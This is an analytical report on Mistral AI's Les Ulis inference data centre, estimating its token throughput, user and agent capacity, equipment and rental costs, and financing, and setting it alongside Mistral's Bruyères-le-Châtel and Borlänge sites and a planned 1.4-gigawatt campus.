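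### Tokens per second

DeepSeek R1, an open Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, is a useful stand-in for Mistral Large 3 because the two are about the same size. Companies have tested R1 extensively on MLPerf, an industry benchmark with common rules. NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* collects results from MLPerf's 2026 round, version 6.1. In 2025 NVIDIA ran R1 in NVFP4, its 4-bit number format, and the 2026 results very probably use the same precision.

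The benchmark has three modes. The offline mode sets no time limit, so the system can use the largest batches. The server mode requires the first token within two seconds and then at least 12.5 tokens a second. The interactive mode requires the first token within 1.5 seconds and then about 67 tokens a second. The table applies the GB300 results to the two GPU estimates for Les Ulis.

| MLPerf mode, DeepSeek R1 | Minimum speed per user | Tokens/s per GPU | Tokens/s, 3,100 GPUs | Tokens/s, 5,100 GPUs |
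|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | none | 9,400 | 29 million | 48 million |
| Server | 12.5 tokens/s | 7,000 | 22 million | 36 million |
| Interactive | 67 tokens/s | 3,600 | 11 million | 18 million |

The interactive mode is the best guide to a modern chat service. Twelve tokens a second is faster than most people read, but a reasoning model generates a lot of reasoning before its answer, so users would wait minutes for the answer at that speed. At full load in the interactive mode, the site would generate between 1 and 1.6 trillion tokens a day. The IT equipment would use 0.15 to 0.25 watt-hours for a 1,000-token answer, about what a 10-watt bulb uses in 1 to 1.5 minutes.

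NVIDIA reported that Mistral Large 3, in NVFP4 on GB200 racks, exceeded 5 million tokens a second per megawatt at 40 tokens a second per user. At that rate, ten megawatts would produce more than 50 million tokens a second, well above the R1 estimates at similar speeds. NVIDIA does not define the megawatt in this figure or say whether the tokens include those in the prompt, and either could explain the gap. The R1 figures are a safer basis for an estimate because MLPerf's rules are public.

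The choice of model matters more than the choice among the chips on Mistral's list. In the server mode, GB200 and B300 GPUs each produced about 5,600 tokens a second with R1, roughly 20% less than the GB300. OpenAI's smaller open model gpt-oss-120b reached 16,100 on the GB300, more than twice R1's output. Mistral could serve many more customers with a compact model than with a large one. Lample said at Mistral's May summit that small, efficient models were making a comeback, VentureBeat reported.

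Long prompts reduce output the most. MLPerf tests R1 mainly with short exam-style questions, whereas a company may ask a model to read an entire contract archive. Wccftech reports a test of DeepSeek with very long prompts in which GB300 racks peaked at 226 tokens a second per GPU. At that rate, the entire Les Ulis site would generate only 0.7 to 1.2 million tokens a second.

The estimates will also soon be out of date. CoreWeave, an American neocloud, ran R1 at the same response speed on the GB200 and on Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, and measured ten times as many tokens per megawatt on Vera Rubin. The gain depends heavily on the speed chosen. In MLPerf's interactive mode, a preview Vera Rubin system produced about 2.7 times as much per GPU as the GB200. Even so, a 10-megawatt site with newer chips could do the work of a much larger one built a year earlier.

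### How many people could use it at once?

In the interactive mode, the site could generate about 170,000 to 280,000 answers at once. It could serve more people than that, because users spend much of a conversation reading and typing. If each person receives a 1,000-token answer every two minutes, the model is generating text for that person only an eighth of the time, so the site could serve 1.3 to 2.2 million people at once.

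With 4,000 tokens per answer, which is common when a model reasons at length, the range falls to 340,000–550,000. Mistral would also need to keep some capacity free for busy hours and broken machines. The number of registered users could be many times larger, because few of them are active at any moment.

Agents are harder to count. An agent that repairs software, for example, reads files, runs a test, reads the result and calls the model again, often hundreds of times. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that replays recorded sessions of this kind. The sessions run for up to 200 turns, and the model's input averages about 27,000 tokens per turn. The test adds agents until the system can no longer meet a set response speed.

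NVIDIA reports 57.5 agents per GB300 GPU with DeepSeek V4 Pro at 30 tokens a second. At that rate, Les Ulis would support about 180,000 to 290,000 agents. NVIDIA's other figure, 61,400 agents per megawatt, would overstate the site's capacity at 614,000 agents. This is because Artificial Analysis counts only the electricity that the GPUs and their memory use, leaving out processors, networking and cooling, while the 10 megawatts at Les Ulis has to power all the computing equipment. The 91,507 agents per megawatt that Forkast quotes for a slower tier of 20 tokens a second has the same problem.

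The number would fall drastically if customers wanted faster agents with longer memories. SemiAnalysis recorded its own staff's programming sessions and replayed them as a benchmark. Quilici and colleagues report that in the runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and only 413 output tokens. Most of the input was already cached from earlier turns.

Mistral AI said in August 2026 that it would offer GLM-5.2 on its platform. SemiAnalysis has results from this benchmark for GLM 5.3, which has the same base. At 4-bit precision and 130 tokens a second per user, each GB300 handled about 17,200 tokens a second, including cached input. If GLM requests were as long as the median DeepSeek request, Les Ulis could answer 600 to 1,000 a second. If each agent made one request every ten seconds, the site could serve only 6,000 to 10,000 agents. This estimate is rough, and using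 the average request length, which is longer than the median, would lower it further.

Faster service reduces capacity further. SemiAnalysis measured DeepSeek V4 Pro on the GB300 at 30,400 tokens a second per GPU when each user received 111 tokens a second, and at 4,500 when each user received 227. Roughly doubling the speed cut output per GPU by 85%. With the same 10 megawatts at Les Ulis, Mistral could sell a fast service to a few customers or a slower one to many.

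### Connections to the outside, and between the racks

The low-latency connections Digital Realty advertises save little time for ordinary text. A round trip through optical fibre takes about 60 milliseconds between Paris and the eastern United States, and a few milliseconds between Paris and a neighbouring country. Quilici and colleagues put the usual time limit for an agent's first token at 200 to 5,000 milliseconds, so the GPU work normally takes much longer than the signal's journey.

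Distance matters more when delays add up or interrupt speech. An agent in France that called an American data centre 200 times would spend about 12 seconds waiting for signals to travel. VentureBeat reported that Mistral was planning a speech model that can listen and talk simultaneously. Such a model would benefit from a site close to its users, because even a short pause is noticeable in conversation.

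Even 18 million tokens a second is less than one gigabit a second of plain text, which a single ordinary fibre link can carry. An inference site needs good connections mainly so that one broken cable does not cut off its customers, and so that companies can reach it over private links. A campus with many network operators suits both purposes.

Training makes much heavier demands on the connections inside the data centre. Each GPU works on a different portion of the training text and calculates how the weights should change. The GPUs must then combine their results before the next step, so a single slow link can hold up thousands of chips. According to VentureBeat, Lacroix described Mistral's engineers at Bruyères-le-Châtel repairing computer trays and fibres to train as fast as the hardware allowed. Because the GPUs work in step, their demand for electricity also rises and falls sharply.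 According to Technology Magazine's *Nvidia GB300 NVL72 Ensures Consistent Data Centre AI Power*, Nvidia added features to the rack that can cut peak grid demand by up to 30%.

Inference is easier than training to divide among racks. One rack can hold a complete copy of a large model and answer requests without waiting for the others. If it fails, the site loses about 2% of its capacity, and users whose requests go to another rack may notice only a short delay while that rack rebuilds their cache. Racks exchange data when an operator separates prefill from decode, but the traffic stays within a small group of machines. A separate 10-megawatt building is therefore fully useful for serving models, though it would be awkward to add to a training run at another site.

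### Are training and inference hardware converging?

Mistral has said that training hardware and inference hardware are converging, and the equipment it buys supports this. Lenovo sells the GB300 rack for both uses, and Mistral offers the GPUs in its cloud for both. The law firm Linklaters, which advised the banks that financed the 13,800 GPUs at Bruyères-le-Châtel, says those machines will train models and provide inference. Training now involves a lot of inference, because developers improve a model's reasoning by having it write many answers and rewarding the good ones.

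Much of this convergence comes from GPU makers adapting their largest systems to inference. NVIDIA describes the GB300 rack as purpose-built for reasoning models, and gave it 50% more computing power in the 4-bit format that operators use for serving. Serving a reasoning model to thousands of people takes many GPUs working closely together, which was once mainly a requirement of training.

The network between racks is still different. According to Lenovo's guide, the very fast links in the GB300 design end at the edge of the rack, so a training run on thousands of GPUs needs a second network to connect the racks. An inference-only site can spend less on this second network. If Mistral installs a full one at Les Ulis, it could train smaller models there at quiet times, since 3,100 to 5,100 GPUs is a substantial cluster. If it doesn't, the hardware will be similar to that at Bruyères-le-Châtel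 but harder to use for training.

Some companies are instead building chips specifically for fast inference. Cerebras makes a processor the size of a whole silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of memory on the chip. SemiAnalysis puts the chip's memory bandwidth at 21 million gigabytes a second, more than 300 times that of an eight-GPU B200 server. OpenAI and other leading developers are evaluating such systems because some customers pay extra for very quick answers.

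Software has narrowed the gap between GPUs and specialised chips. In SemiAnalysis' tests, a program called TileRT reached 340 tokens a second for one user on a B200 server by keeping each GPU working continuously instead of starting thousands of separate operations. It can handle only one request at a time on each server, which makes it expensive. But an operator can switch the same GPUs back to ordinary batching within hours, while a company that has bought specialised chips can't repurpose them so easily if its forecast of demand is wrong. A 10-megawatt site has little room for separate fleets, so that flexibility is a good reason to use general-purpose GPUs. Mistral's remark is therefore a fair description of its own purchases, but the wider market for inference chips is becoming more varied.

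## Who pays for it?

Digital Realty paid for the building at Les Ulis, and Mistral pays for the computers and the rent. Neither company has published a price. Judging by comparable projects, Digital Realty probably spent about €100 million on 10 megawatts of space. The computers probably cost Mistral between €200 million and €400 million, with rent and electricity adding up to €20 million a year.

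The only published sum that includes the site is the €4 billion for Mistral's whole infrastructure programme in France and Sweden, according to W.Media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering* (2026).

Mistral took out an $830 million loan in March 2026 for the 13,800 GPUs at Bruyères-le-Châtel, two months before it announced Les Ulis. The lawyers for both the borrower and the banks connect the loan only with Bruyères-le-Châtel. Much of the coverage of Les Ulis also mentions the loan, so a reader could easily conclude that it pays for the new data centre. VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Vibe, expands into industrial AI*, for example, reports both.

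### What the landlord and the tenant each spend

Coquio, Digital Realty's French head, told the deputies that, as a rule, a data centre costs €10 million per megawatt, or €1 billion for 100 megawatts (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 43*, 2026). He said the ratio is about the same for every operator because bigger sites bring no economies of scale. The building's structure and interior make up less than a fifth of the investment, and much of the rest is electrical and cooling equipment.

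That gives about €100 million for Mistral's 10 megawatts. The rule may slightly underestimate the cost of a new AI campus. Pure DC, a London-based developer, borrowed €1.3 billion for the first 110 megawatts of a campus in Finland, according to EnterpriseAM's *Oaktree-backed Pure DC lines up USD 1.9 bn financing framework* (2026). That is almost €12 million per megawatt in debt alone.

Mistral pays its share of the building's cost through its rent, which is also secret. Coquio's testimony allows a rough estimate. He expected revenue of about €500 million in France in 2026 from about 250 megawatts of contracted IT power, or €2 million per megawatt. At that rate, 10 megawatts would bring in €20 million a year, presumably including the electricity that Digital Realty resells. That figure may be too high for Mistral, since a tenant taking 10 megawatts at once can usually negotiate a better rate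 than one renting a few racks.

The computers cost far more than the space. Coquio told the deputies that customers in Marseille invest four euros in hardware and software for every euro his company invests. The same ratio would mean €400 million at Les Ulis, but it is only a rough guide. The Marseille customers include telecoms, cloud and cybersecurity companies, whereas Mistral writes much of its own software and needs unusually expensive chips.

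The Bruyères loan suggests a lower figure of €16 million per megawatt, based on about €722 million for a 44-megawatt site. That understates the cost of a complete data centre, because the loan paid for equipment and another company, Eclairion, built the data centre itself. It probably understates the cost of the equipment too, because banks seldom lend the full price of what they finance and the new GPU racks would draw only about 26 of the 44 megawatts. Dividing the loan by 26 megawatts gives €28 million per megawatt.

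Counting GPUs avoids the uncertainty about power. The Bruyères loan comes to about €52,000 per GPU. Les Ulis probably has room for 3,100 to 5,100 GPUs, so an equivalent loan would be €160 million to €270 million. Assuming the banks lent 80% of the cost at Bruyères, the machines at Les Ulis would cost €200 million to €330 million.

Mistral's Swedish project, at Borlänge, looks much more expensive. Its announced cost is €1.2 billion for 23 megawatts, or €52 million per megawatt, more than three times the figure from the Bruyères loan. Most of the difference probably comes from what each sum covers. Dagens PS's *Rekord* describes the €1.2 billion as a joint investment by Mistral and EcoDataCenter, although The Straits Times attributes all of it to Mistral. EcoDataCenter will design, build and run the infrastructure, according to Tech.eu's *Mistral boss calls for European unity in AI race* (2026).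 The Swedish sum therefore seems to include a building as well as computers. Coquio's ratios for the two add up to €50 million per megawatt, close to the Swedish figure.

The Swedish site will also use Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips, which may cost more per megawatt. Heise's *European AI Autonomy* says that the site will "initially" provide 23 megawatts, so part of the budget may be for a later expansion.

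| Basis of the estimate | Cost per MW | Cost of 10 MW | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coquio's rule for data centres | €10 million | €100 million | Building, power and cooling |
| Coquio's ratio for customers | €40 million | €400 million | Hardware and software |
| Bruyères loan, all 44 MW | €16 million | €160 million | Borrowed part of the cost of the GPUs |
| Bruyères loan, new GPU racks only | €28 million | €280 million | Borrowed part of the cost of the GPUs |
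| Borlänge project | €52 million | €520 million | Apparently both building and machines |

### Can €4 billion pay for 200 megawatts?

€4 billion spread over the 200 megawatts that Mistral wants by the end of 2027 is €20 million per megawatt. At the Swedish rate, the same money would buy only 77 megawatts, and all 200 would cost more than €10 billion.

Renting buildings reduces what Mistral must pay to reach the target, but probably not by enough. If landlords paid for all the buildings, Mistral would still have to buy €8 billion of equipment by Coquio's ratio, or €5.6 billion by the higher estimate from Bruyères. The total is below €4 billion only at the lowest figure in the table, €16 million per megawatt, which excludes whatever Mistral paid from its own funds.

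The €4 billion is even tighter if it includes money Mistral has already committed. Subtracting €1.2 billion for Borlänge and €722 million for Bruyères leaves about €2.1 billion for the remaining 133 megawatts, including Les Ulis, or again about €16 million per megawatt. The €4 billion is therefore probably only part of the cost of reaching 200 megawatts, with landlords, customers or further lenders paying the rest. W.Media also mentions Mistral's goal of one gigawatt by 2030 as part of the same programme, but €4 billion spread over a gigawatt is €4 million per megawatt, which would not even pay for the buildings.

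The European Investment Bank (EIB), which the EU's member states own, may also be a lender. The EIB's *TECH-EU MISTRAL AI GPU PROJECT FINANCING* (2026) describes a proposed loan of about €1 billion towards a €3 billion project to build GPU capacity in France and Sweden. The bank began appraising the project on 18 May 2026, ten days before Mistral announced Les Ulis. Its summary, published in July, does not name any sites, so the French part could include Les Ulis. The EIB's board had not approved the loan by then.

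### How the banks lent against chips

Mistral could finance Les Ulis by borrowing against its inference machines, in the same way it borrowed for Bruyères. The Bruyères loan was Mistral's first debt and came from seven banks: Bpifrance (France's public investment bank), BNP Paribas, Crédit Agricole CIB, HSBC, La Banque Postale, Natixis and Japan's MUFG.

Linklaters, which advised the banks, calls the deal the first limited recourse financing of GPU infrastructure in Europe. In limited recourse lending, the banks rely mainly on one project's income and assets for repayment and have limited claims on the rest of the borrower's business. With an ordinary company loan, the bank can usually pursue the whole company. Investors have long financed wind farms and toll roads with limited recourse loans. The borrower often puts the project into a separate company and pledges its equipment and contracts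 to the banks, which can take them over if payments stop.

Neither side has disclosed what secures Mistral's loan, but it is presumably mainly the GPUs and the income from them. The interest rate and repayment period are also unknown, and Laurent noted in March that Mistral had not specified the terms. Gide, the law firm that advised Mistral, says the loan has two parts, one of about $720 million and one of about €94 million.

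The press gives different euro amounts for the same loan, partly because of this split. Laurent converted $830 million to €722 million, at about $1.15 to the euro, and the two parts add up to nearly the same amount at that rate. Other reports gave €705 million, which implies a rate of about $1.18. Desmarais gave €750 million, which is probably a mistake. It implies a rate of $1.11, but the same article converted the Swedish investment at $1.17, which would make the loan about €711 million.

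Borrowing mostly in dollars creates a currency risk, because a European company's repayments cost more when the dollar rises. Both law firms had specialists working on hedging or derivatives, which can protect a borrower against changes in exchange rates or interest rates, so Mistral has probably covered some of that currency risk.

Gide also says that the capacity at Bruyères "will notably be made available to Nvidia", but not how much of it or at what price. If Nvidia is paying for it, the banks can count on income from one of the world's richest companies as well as from Mistral's own customers. But Nvidia would then also be helping Mistral pay for Nvidia's chips.

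### Why idle machines are expensive

A wind farm can earn money for decades, which gives banks time to recover a loan. GPUs lose their value much faster. They may keep working for years, but newer chips produce more tokens from the same electricity, so operators that have them can charge less. The tenfold gain that CoreWeave measured on Vera Rubin shows how large the gap can be after one generation. According to the EIB, European companies invest too little in such equipment partly because its economic life and future demand are uncertain.

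A calculation for Les Ulis shows how much this matters. Suppose the site has 4,000 GPUs, the equipment cost €300 million, and Mistral pays €20 million a year for space and electricity. Suppose also that each GPU generates 3,600 tokens a second, as the GB300 did with DeepSeek R1 in MLPerf's interactive mode. The table gives the cost of a million generated tokens, excluding interest, staff and model development.

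| Average share of capacity in use | Equipment lasts five years | Equipment lasts three years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | €0.18 | €0.26 |
| 50% | €0.35 | €0.53 |
| 25% | €0.70 | €1.06 |

Halving the use doubles the cost of each token, because Mistral has to pay for the machines whether or not anyone sends requests. The table doesn't account for the electricity a quiet site would save. Office workers in Europe leave capacity free for much of the night, so Mistral has good reason to look for customers in other time zones, or for agents that can work overnight.

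A bank would want its money back early because the equipment could lose value faster than its accounting value falls. If the equipment at Les Ulis is written off evenly over five years, 40% of its cost, or €120 million, would still be on the books after three. Selling it then might bring in much less if newer chips had become plentiful.

### The share issue of September 2026

Mistral raised a much larger sum, €3 billion, by selling shares in a round announced on 8 September 2026. Samsung Electronics led the round with the Scaleup Europe Fund and the American investor PSG Equity. Advent, the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and funds managed by BlackRock also became shareholders, according to Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D to push sovereign AI* (2026). Existing shareholders such as ASML, BNP Paribas and Bpifrance invested again. In July, Reuters' *Samsung in talks to invest in Mistral at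 20 billion euro valuation* cited a Financial Times report that Samsung might invest about €1 billion, but the accounts of the completed round give only the total.

The valuation of more than €21 billion includes the new money. FrenchWeb's *Avec 3 milliards d’euros, MISTRAL change de métier* calculated that the company was worth a little over €18 billion beforehand. On that basis, its value had risen by about 54% in a year, not the 80% calculated from the headline figures, and the new investors together received at most 14.3% of the company. FrenchWeb noted that Mistral had not said whether the round included sales of existing shares. Money from such sales would go to the sellers, so it could not pay for computers.

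Accounts of the funding round's purpose vary. Landauro and Howcroft's *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round* reports that Johan Bergqvist, Mistral's chief financial officer, spoke of powering the company's models and investing in frontier research. FinTech Global's *Mistral raises €3bn to make sovereign AI the frontier* mentions computing capacity for training. In a Bloomberg interview carried by The Straits Times, Mensch said the business involves owning "significant assets" such as data centres.

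None of them mentioned Les Ulis, and the September money probably did not pay for its first machines. The site was due to open by the end of that month, so its GPUs would have needed to be on order well before the round closed. Mistral could have paid for them from its revenue or the €1.7 billion it raised in 2025, or it could have leased them. The money from the new shares may still help with later payments, and the added equity makes it easier for the company to borrow.

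Some of the money behind Mistral is public. Luxembourg invested directly, and Bpifrance is a shareholder and a lender. The European Commission is a founding investor in the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the Swedish firm EQT manages and aims to raise to €5 billion, according to Dagens PS. Taxpayers in several countries therefore carry part of the risk of Mistral's expansion, though no government has announced a subsidy for Les Ulis.

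Several of the private backers have more than one connection with Mistral. BNP Paribas was its first customer and is now also a lender and a shareholder. Nvidia sells the chips, owns shares in Mistral and is apparently going to use capacity at Bruyères. Such investors may be more patient than others because they gain from Mistral's growth in several ways, but for the same reason their support is weaker evidence that the data centres will pay for themselves.

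### Revenue against these sums

Mistral's revenue is growing quickly but is still small compared with the cost of its building plans. Tech Jack Solutions' *Mistral AI Reportedly Valued at $14B After $200M in 2025 Revenue*, citing a Forbes profile, puts 2025 revenue at $200 million, while VentureBeat put it at €200 million. Annualised revenue had passed $400 million by February 2026, up from $20 million a year earlier, according to The Next Web (2026). Annualised revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so for a growing company it is higher than actual revenue over the past year.

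At Davos in January, Mensch said that Mistral's revenue should exceed €1 billion in 2026. In September, Bergqvist told Reuters that the company was on track for $1 billion (about €860 million) of annual recurring revenue by the end of the year. That figure describes the pace in December rather than the total for the year. Tech Jack Solutions attributes to Mensch a target of $80 million a month by December, which is nearly the same.

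If annualised revenue rose steadily from $400 million in February to $1 billion in December, Mistral would take in about $700 million (€600 million) over the year. One-off projects and sales of computing capacity could add to that, as recurring revenue may not include them. Even so, Bergqvist's forecast seems less ambitious than Mensch's.

If Mistral's revenue is €600 million, equipment for Les Ulis costing €200 million to €400 million would take a third to two-thirds of it. The €4 billion programme would cost more than six times that revenue. Mistral also has to pay staff and train new models, so at this level of sales it needs outside money for most of the programme.

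### Is the spending prudent?

When Mistral rents GPUs, the cloud company takes part of what Mistral's customers pay as its profit margin. The first argument for the data centre is that Mistral can keep that margin by using its own machines, if it keeps them busy. Inference is a reasonable place to start because, as FrenchWeb observes, it can produce steadier demand than training.

*Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that large companies have also bought multi-year units of capacity that Mistral has not yet built. Microsoft agreed in July to spend billions on Mistral's European infrastructure. If these commitments are firm, they considerably reduce the risk of idle machines.

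ChannelNews' *Mistral AI finance son futur datacenter français par un emprunt* interprets the March loan as a sign that the lenders considered the commercial prospects solid. This is plausible, since banks with limited recourse have a strong reason to examine a project's income. But a public bank took part and Nvidia may be a customer, so the loan does not show that the lenders would lend on Mistral's ordinary sales alone.

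The Decoder's *Mistral AI borrows 830 million dollars to operate a new data center* warns that the debt is a risk for both the company and the banks, because Mistral is unlikely to become profitable soon. Borrowing lets the existing shareholders keep their stakes, but Mistral must make the repayments even in a bad year. FrenchWeb is also concerned about margins. Software can be very profitable once a company has developed it, whereas computing capacity needs electricity, maintenance and regular replacement. Mistral could therefore reach its revenue target and still make little money if much of the growth came from renting out GPUs. FrenchWeb adds that Mistral would become dependent on Microsoft if Microsoft accounted for a large share of demand.

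The case that Mistral is being prudent is stronger for Les Ulis alone. Mistral avoided about €100 million of building costs by renting, and the machines would cost at most about a seventh of what it raised in September. If demand fell short, it could move training or research work onto some of the GPUs, or stop buying capacity elsewhere. The main unknown is the length of the lease, because with a long one Mistral would have to keep paying rent after the first machines were obsolete.

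The full programme is a bigger gamble. At €28 million per megawatt, the entire €3 billion from September would equip only about 110 megawatts and leave nothing for research, so Mistral will almost certainly have to borrow again. Banks were still making such loans that month. Mayer Brown (2026) advised the lenders on up to $3.1 billion for Nvidia-based computing in South-East Asia. Those lenders included Natixis, one of the seven banks behind the Bruyères loan. By November, however, EnterpriseAM reported that finance for large AI campuses had become more expensive and lenders more selective. Pure DC could still raise money, but it had buildings leased to Microsoft and others, whereas Mistral would be asking banks to lend against chips, which age much faster.

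## How does it fit with Mistral's other data centres, and has it opened?

Les Ulis is the smallest of the three data-centre sites Mistral has named. The others are Bruyères-le-Châtel, also south of Paris, and Borlänge in Sweden. Together the three total about 77 megawatts, but Mistral wants 200 megawatts by the end of 2027 and up to a gigawatt by 2030. Les Ulis was due to open by the end of September 2026, but as of early December there appears to be no public confirmation that it did.

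### From rented clouds to Mistral Compute

Mistral used to train its models on machines rented from Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, according to BeBeez's *Vive la révolution* (2025), a reprint of a feature from the trade publication Data Center Dynamics (DCD). Mistral found an alternative in the summer of 2024. The French government wanted the company to get its computing power in France and approached data-centre operators for help. One was Eclairion, a young company preparing a site at Bruyères-le-Châtel. Charles Huot, its head of development, told DCD that nobody else in France could find 40 megawatts for 2025.

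By June 2025 Mistral had decided to sell computing capacity as well as use it. Mistral AI's *Mistral Compute* (2025), the post that launched the business, describes services ranging from bare servers on which customers install their own software to a platform that Mistral manages for them. The company said it had struggled with scarce GPUs and patchy software while training its own models, and had ended up with a platform that others could use. It also objected to two or three powerful companies owning the world's AI infrastructure.

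Mistral's need for GPUs rises and falls with its training runs, so selling capacity to outside customers can also help pay for machines that would otherwise stand idle. Mistral did not mention this advantage.

Mistral AI dates its internal decision to start the business to April 2025, two months before the launch and three months before the first GB200 racks arrived. Mistral had an early version of its software running on those racks in December. Production work began in February 2026, and the first outside customers followed in March. Mistral advertises this as going from nothing to a cloud in under a year, which is correct if counted from April 2025.

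In February 2026 Mistral agreed to buy Koyeb, a Paris cloud company with 13 employees. It was Mistral's first acquisition, according to Techzine's *Mistral AI secures its first acquisition with Koyeb*. Koyeb specialises in serverless computing, in which a customer supplies a program and the provider decides which machines run it, adding machines when requests increase and releasing them when requests stop. Koyeb was running tens of thousands of applications this way in ten locations, and expected its platform to become a core part of Mistral Compute within months (Koyeb, 2026).

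Koyeb's serverless software is well suited to an inference site because it lets customers share GPUs. If each customer reserved its own, many GPUs would sit idle for much of the day. Koyeb also brought sandboxes, closed environments in which an AI agent can run code without endangering other systems. Neither company has said whether Les Ulis will use any of this.

Mistral still rents computing capacity. It promised at the launch to keep offering its models through the large cloud companies. In August 2026 it began letting customers choose between Europe and the United States for inference, according to The Next Web's *Five of Europe’s biggest companies just bought compute Mistral has not built*. None of Mistral's named sites is in the United States, so it presumably rents machines there. Les Ulis can reduce Mistral's dependence on rented GPUs in Europe, but the company will probably keep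 renting some capacity for years.

### Bruyères-le-Châtel, the training site

Bruyères-le-Châtel is about 40 kilometres south of Paris and, like Les Ulis, in the Essonne. Keith Breed of the property firm CBRE told DCD that about 85% of French data-centre capacity is in the Paris area, particularly to the south, where permits and power are easier to get.

Mistral is a tenant at Les Ulis too. The site belongs to Eclairion, which is owned by the investment firm HPC Group. The asset manager Tikehau Capital has put €160 million into Eclairion, according to DCD's *French data center firm Eclairion raises €50m, hosts Mistral AI cluster*.

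Unlike Digital Realty's halls, the site has four open steel platforms of 2,500 square metres each. Eclairion, which built them, puts the computers there in large containers, with the liquid-cooling equipment alongside, and can replace a container without rebuilding anything. The plan for Mistral was 66 containers drawing 600 kilowatts each. They would fill two platforms and use all the power then available, so the other two could not be used until the site had more electricity.

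Mistral originally planned for another company to build the cluster. In March 2025, the AI cloud company Fluidstack announced that it would build an 18,000-GPU cluster for Mistral at Eclairion's site, with the first part running by that summer (Fluidstack, 2025). DCD's feature, written a few months later, instead names the French cloud company Scaleway as the hardware supplier. The two companies may have had different roles, or Scaleway may have taken over some of the work.

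Fluidstack later left Bruyères and dropped a separate one-gigawatt project at Bosquel, in northern France, according to a March 2026 Bloomberg report cited in The Energy Mag's *Fluidstack Abandons $11B France AI Data Center Projects, Pivoting to US expansion* (2026). It had won larger contracts in the United States, including a $50 billion agreement with Anthropic. Mistral announced its loan for 13,800 GPUs less than two weeks after the Bloomberg report, and FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL mobilise 705 millions d’euros pour son data center* described Mistral as apparently going ahead alone.

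The withdrawal therefore left Mistral with more control and more of the financial risk. A neocloud that buys the chips bears much of the loss if they age faster than expected. At Bruyères, Mistral and its banks would now bear that loss.

#### One site or two?

Sources put Bruyères at either 40 or 44 megawatts. Fluidstack and ActuIA's *Mistral AI and Nvidia towards a sovereign AI infrastructure in Europe* used the older figure of 40 in 2025, and Koyeb repeated it in February 2026. That figure matches the 66 containers, which at 600 kilowatts each total 39.6 megawatts. Mistral gave 44 megawatts when it announced the loan, and most reports have used that figure since.

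The 44-megawatt data centre financed by the loan and the 40-megawatt cluster at Eclairion are almost certainly the same facility, although The Next Web counts them separately, which would give Mistral 84 megawatts around Paris. Heise reported that the new GPUs would bring installed capacity "to" 44 megawatts, which makes 44 the total. Eclairion also didn't expect its next 60 megawatts of grid power until about 2027, and other customers were waiting for it. A few extra containers or a revised rating could account for the four-megawatt difference.

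#### Which GPUs are there?

The number of GPUs is less clear, because the loan paid for 13,800 GB300s but NVIDIA reported 18,000 GB200 systems around June 2026.

In 2025 NVIDIA described the first phase as 18,000 "Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra GPUs". The GB200 belongs to the Blackwell generation and the GB300 to Blackwell Ultra, so the plan was for a mixture. If the 13,800 GB300s are part of the 18,000, the other 4,200 would be GB200s.

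No company has published this split, but the electricity and the dates are consistent with it. At 72 GPUs per rack, 18,000 GPUs would fill 250 racks, which would draw about 35 megawatts at 140 kilowatts per rack and leave a reasonable amount of power for networks and storage. Data Center Map's *Eclairion Bruyères-le-Châtel* lists a limit of 200 kilowatts per rack, so the site could supply racks like these. The GB200s also arrived first, which fits with Mistral starting with a small batch of the older chip.

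On this reading, NVIDIA's 2026 post probably gives the planned total but the wrong chip. The post also wrongly places Bruyères-le-Châtel in northern France. If Les Ulis has similar hardware, the ratio of 18,000 GPUs to 44 megawatts makes about 4,100 GPUs the best estimate for that site.

#### What Mistral has trained there

In October 2026 Mistral released a preview of Mistral Large 4, a model with a trillion weights. Mistral trained it for two months on 4,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs in its own European data centres, according to Digi24's *Franța intră în cursa cu giganții AI din China*. Bruyères was the only Mistral site known to be running, so the training almost certainly happened there. Grace Blackwell can mean either the GB200 or the GB300, but 4,000 is close to the 4,200 GB200s that the mixture implies.

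At ten megawatts, Les Ulis is small by the standards of the American companies, but it could hold roughly as many GPUs as the cluster on which Mistral trained its largest model.

The training run used less than a quarter of the GPUs planned for Bruyères, so it is unclear why Mistral needs a separate inference site. Some of the other GPUs may not have been working yet. Outside customers use part of the site, and Nvidia is to have some of it. Lample also said that Mistral's models would improve as it expanded its training capacity after the September share issue, which suggests that future runs will be larger. Running inference elsewhere would keep training runs and customers' requests from competing for the same GPUs. This is a convincing reason for a separate site if Bruyères is nearly full, but Mistral does not publish how much of it is in use.

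### Borlänge

Mistral's Swedish site is in Kvarnsveden, a closed paper mill at Borlänge in the Dalarna region. The battery company Northvolt had earlier planned a factory on the same land, according to Dagens PS. Paper mills use a lot of electricity, so a former mill may well have a stronger grid connection than an empty field, although neither partner has given that as the reason for choosing it.

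EcoDataCenter is to run the site, which should provide 23 megawatts from 2027 and use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Mistral includes the site in the history of Mistral Compute but has not said how it will divide the machines between training and inference, or between itself and its customers.

Borlänge has about half the megawatts of Bruyères but could do as much inference. Even if its Vera Rubin chips produced only twice as many tokens per megawatt as GB200s, far less than the gain CoreWeave measured, Borlänge would match a 46-megawatt site with GB200s. Totals in megawatts therefore understate how much inference newer sites can do.

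### The 1.4-gigawatt campus

Mistral and its partners plan a much larger project outside Paris. It stems from a February 2025 agreement in which the United Arab Emirates and France announced €30 billion to €50 billion of investment in French AI, including a 1.4-gigawatt data centre. That May, Mistral, Bpifrance, Nvidia and the Emirati investment fund MGX said they would form a joint venture to deliver it. DCD reported that it could be operating by 2028. The partners had not disclosed the location at that point.

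Mistral's role at the campus differs from its role at the other sites. As a partner in the venture, it would have some say over the campus and could also be one of its users. Neither the size of its stake nor the capacity it would receive is public. NVIDIA's 2026 post describes the campus as the anchor of a planned network of data centres and says Mistral is "working with" the other partners to expand it. In August, The Next Web reported only that the four had discussed the site and that it might start in 2028.

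The campus would have more capacity than Mistral's target for 2030, so the company presumably does not count all of it as its own. A third of it would still be about 470 megawatts, six times the total of the three named sites. The campus therefore matters a great deal for the 2030 target, but it won't contribute to the 2027 target unless it opens early.

### How far is Mistral from its targets?

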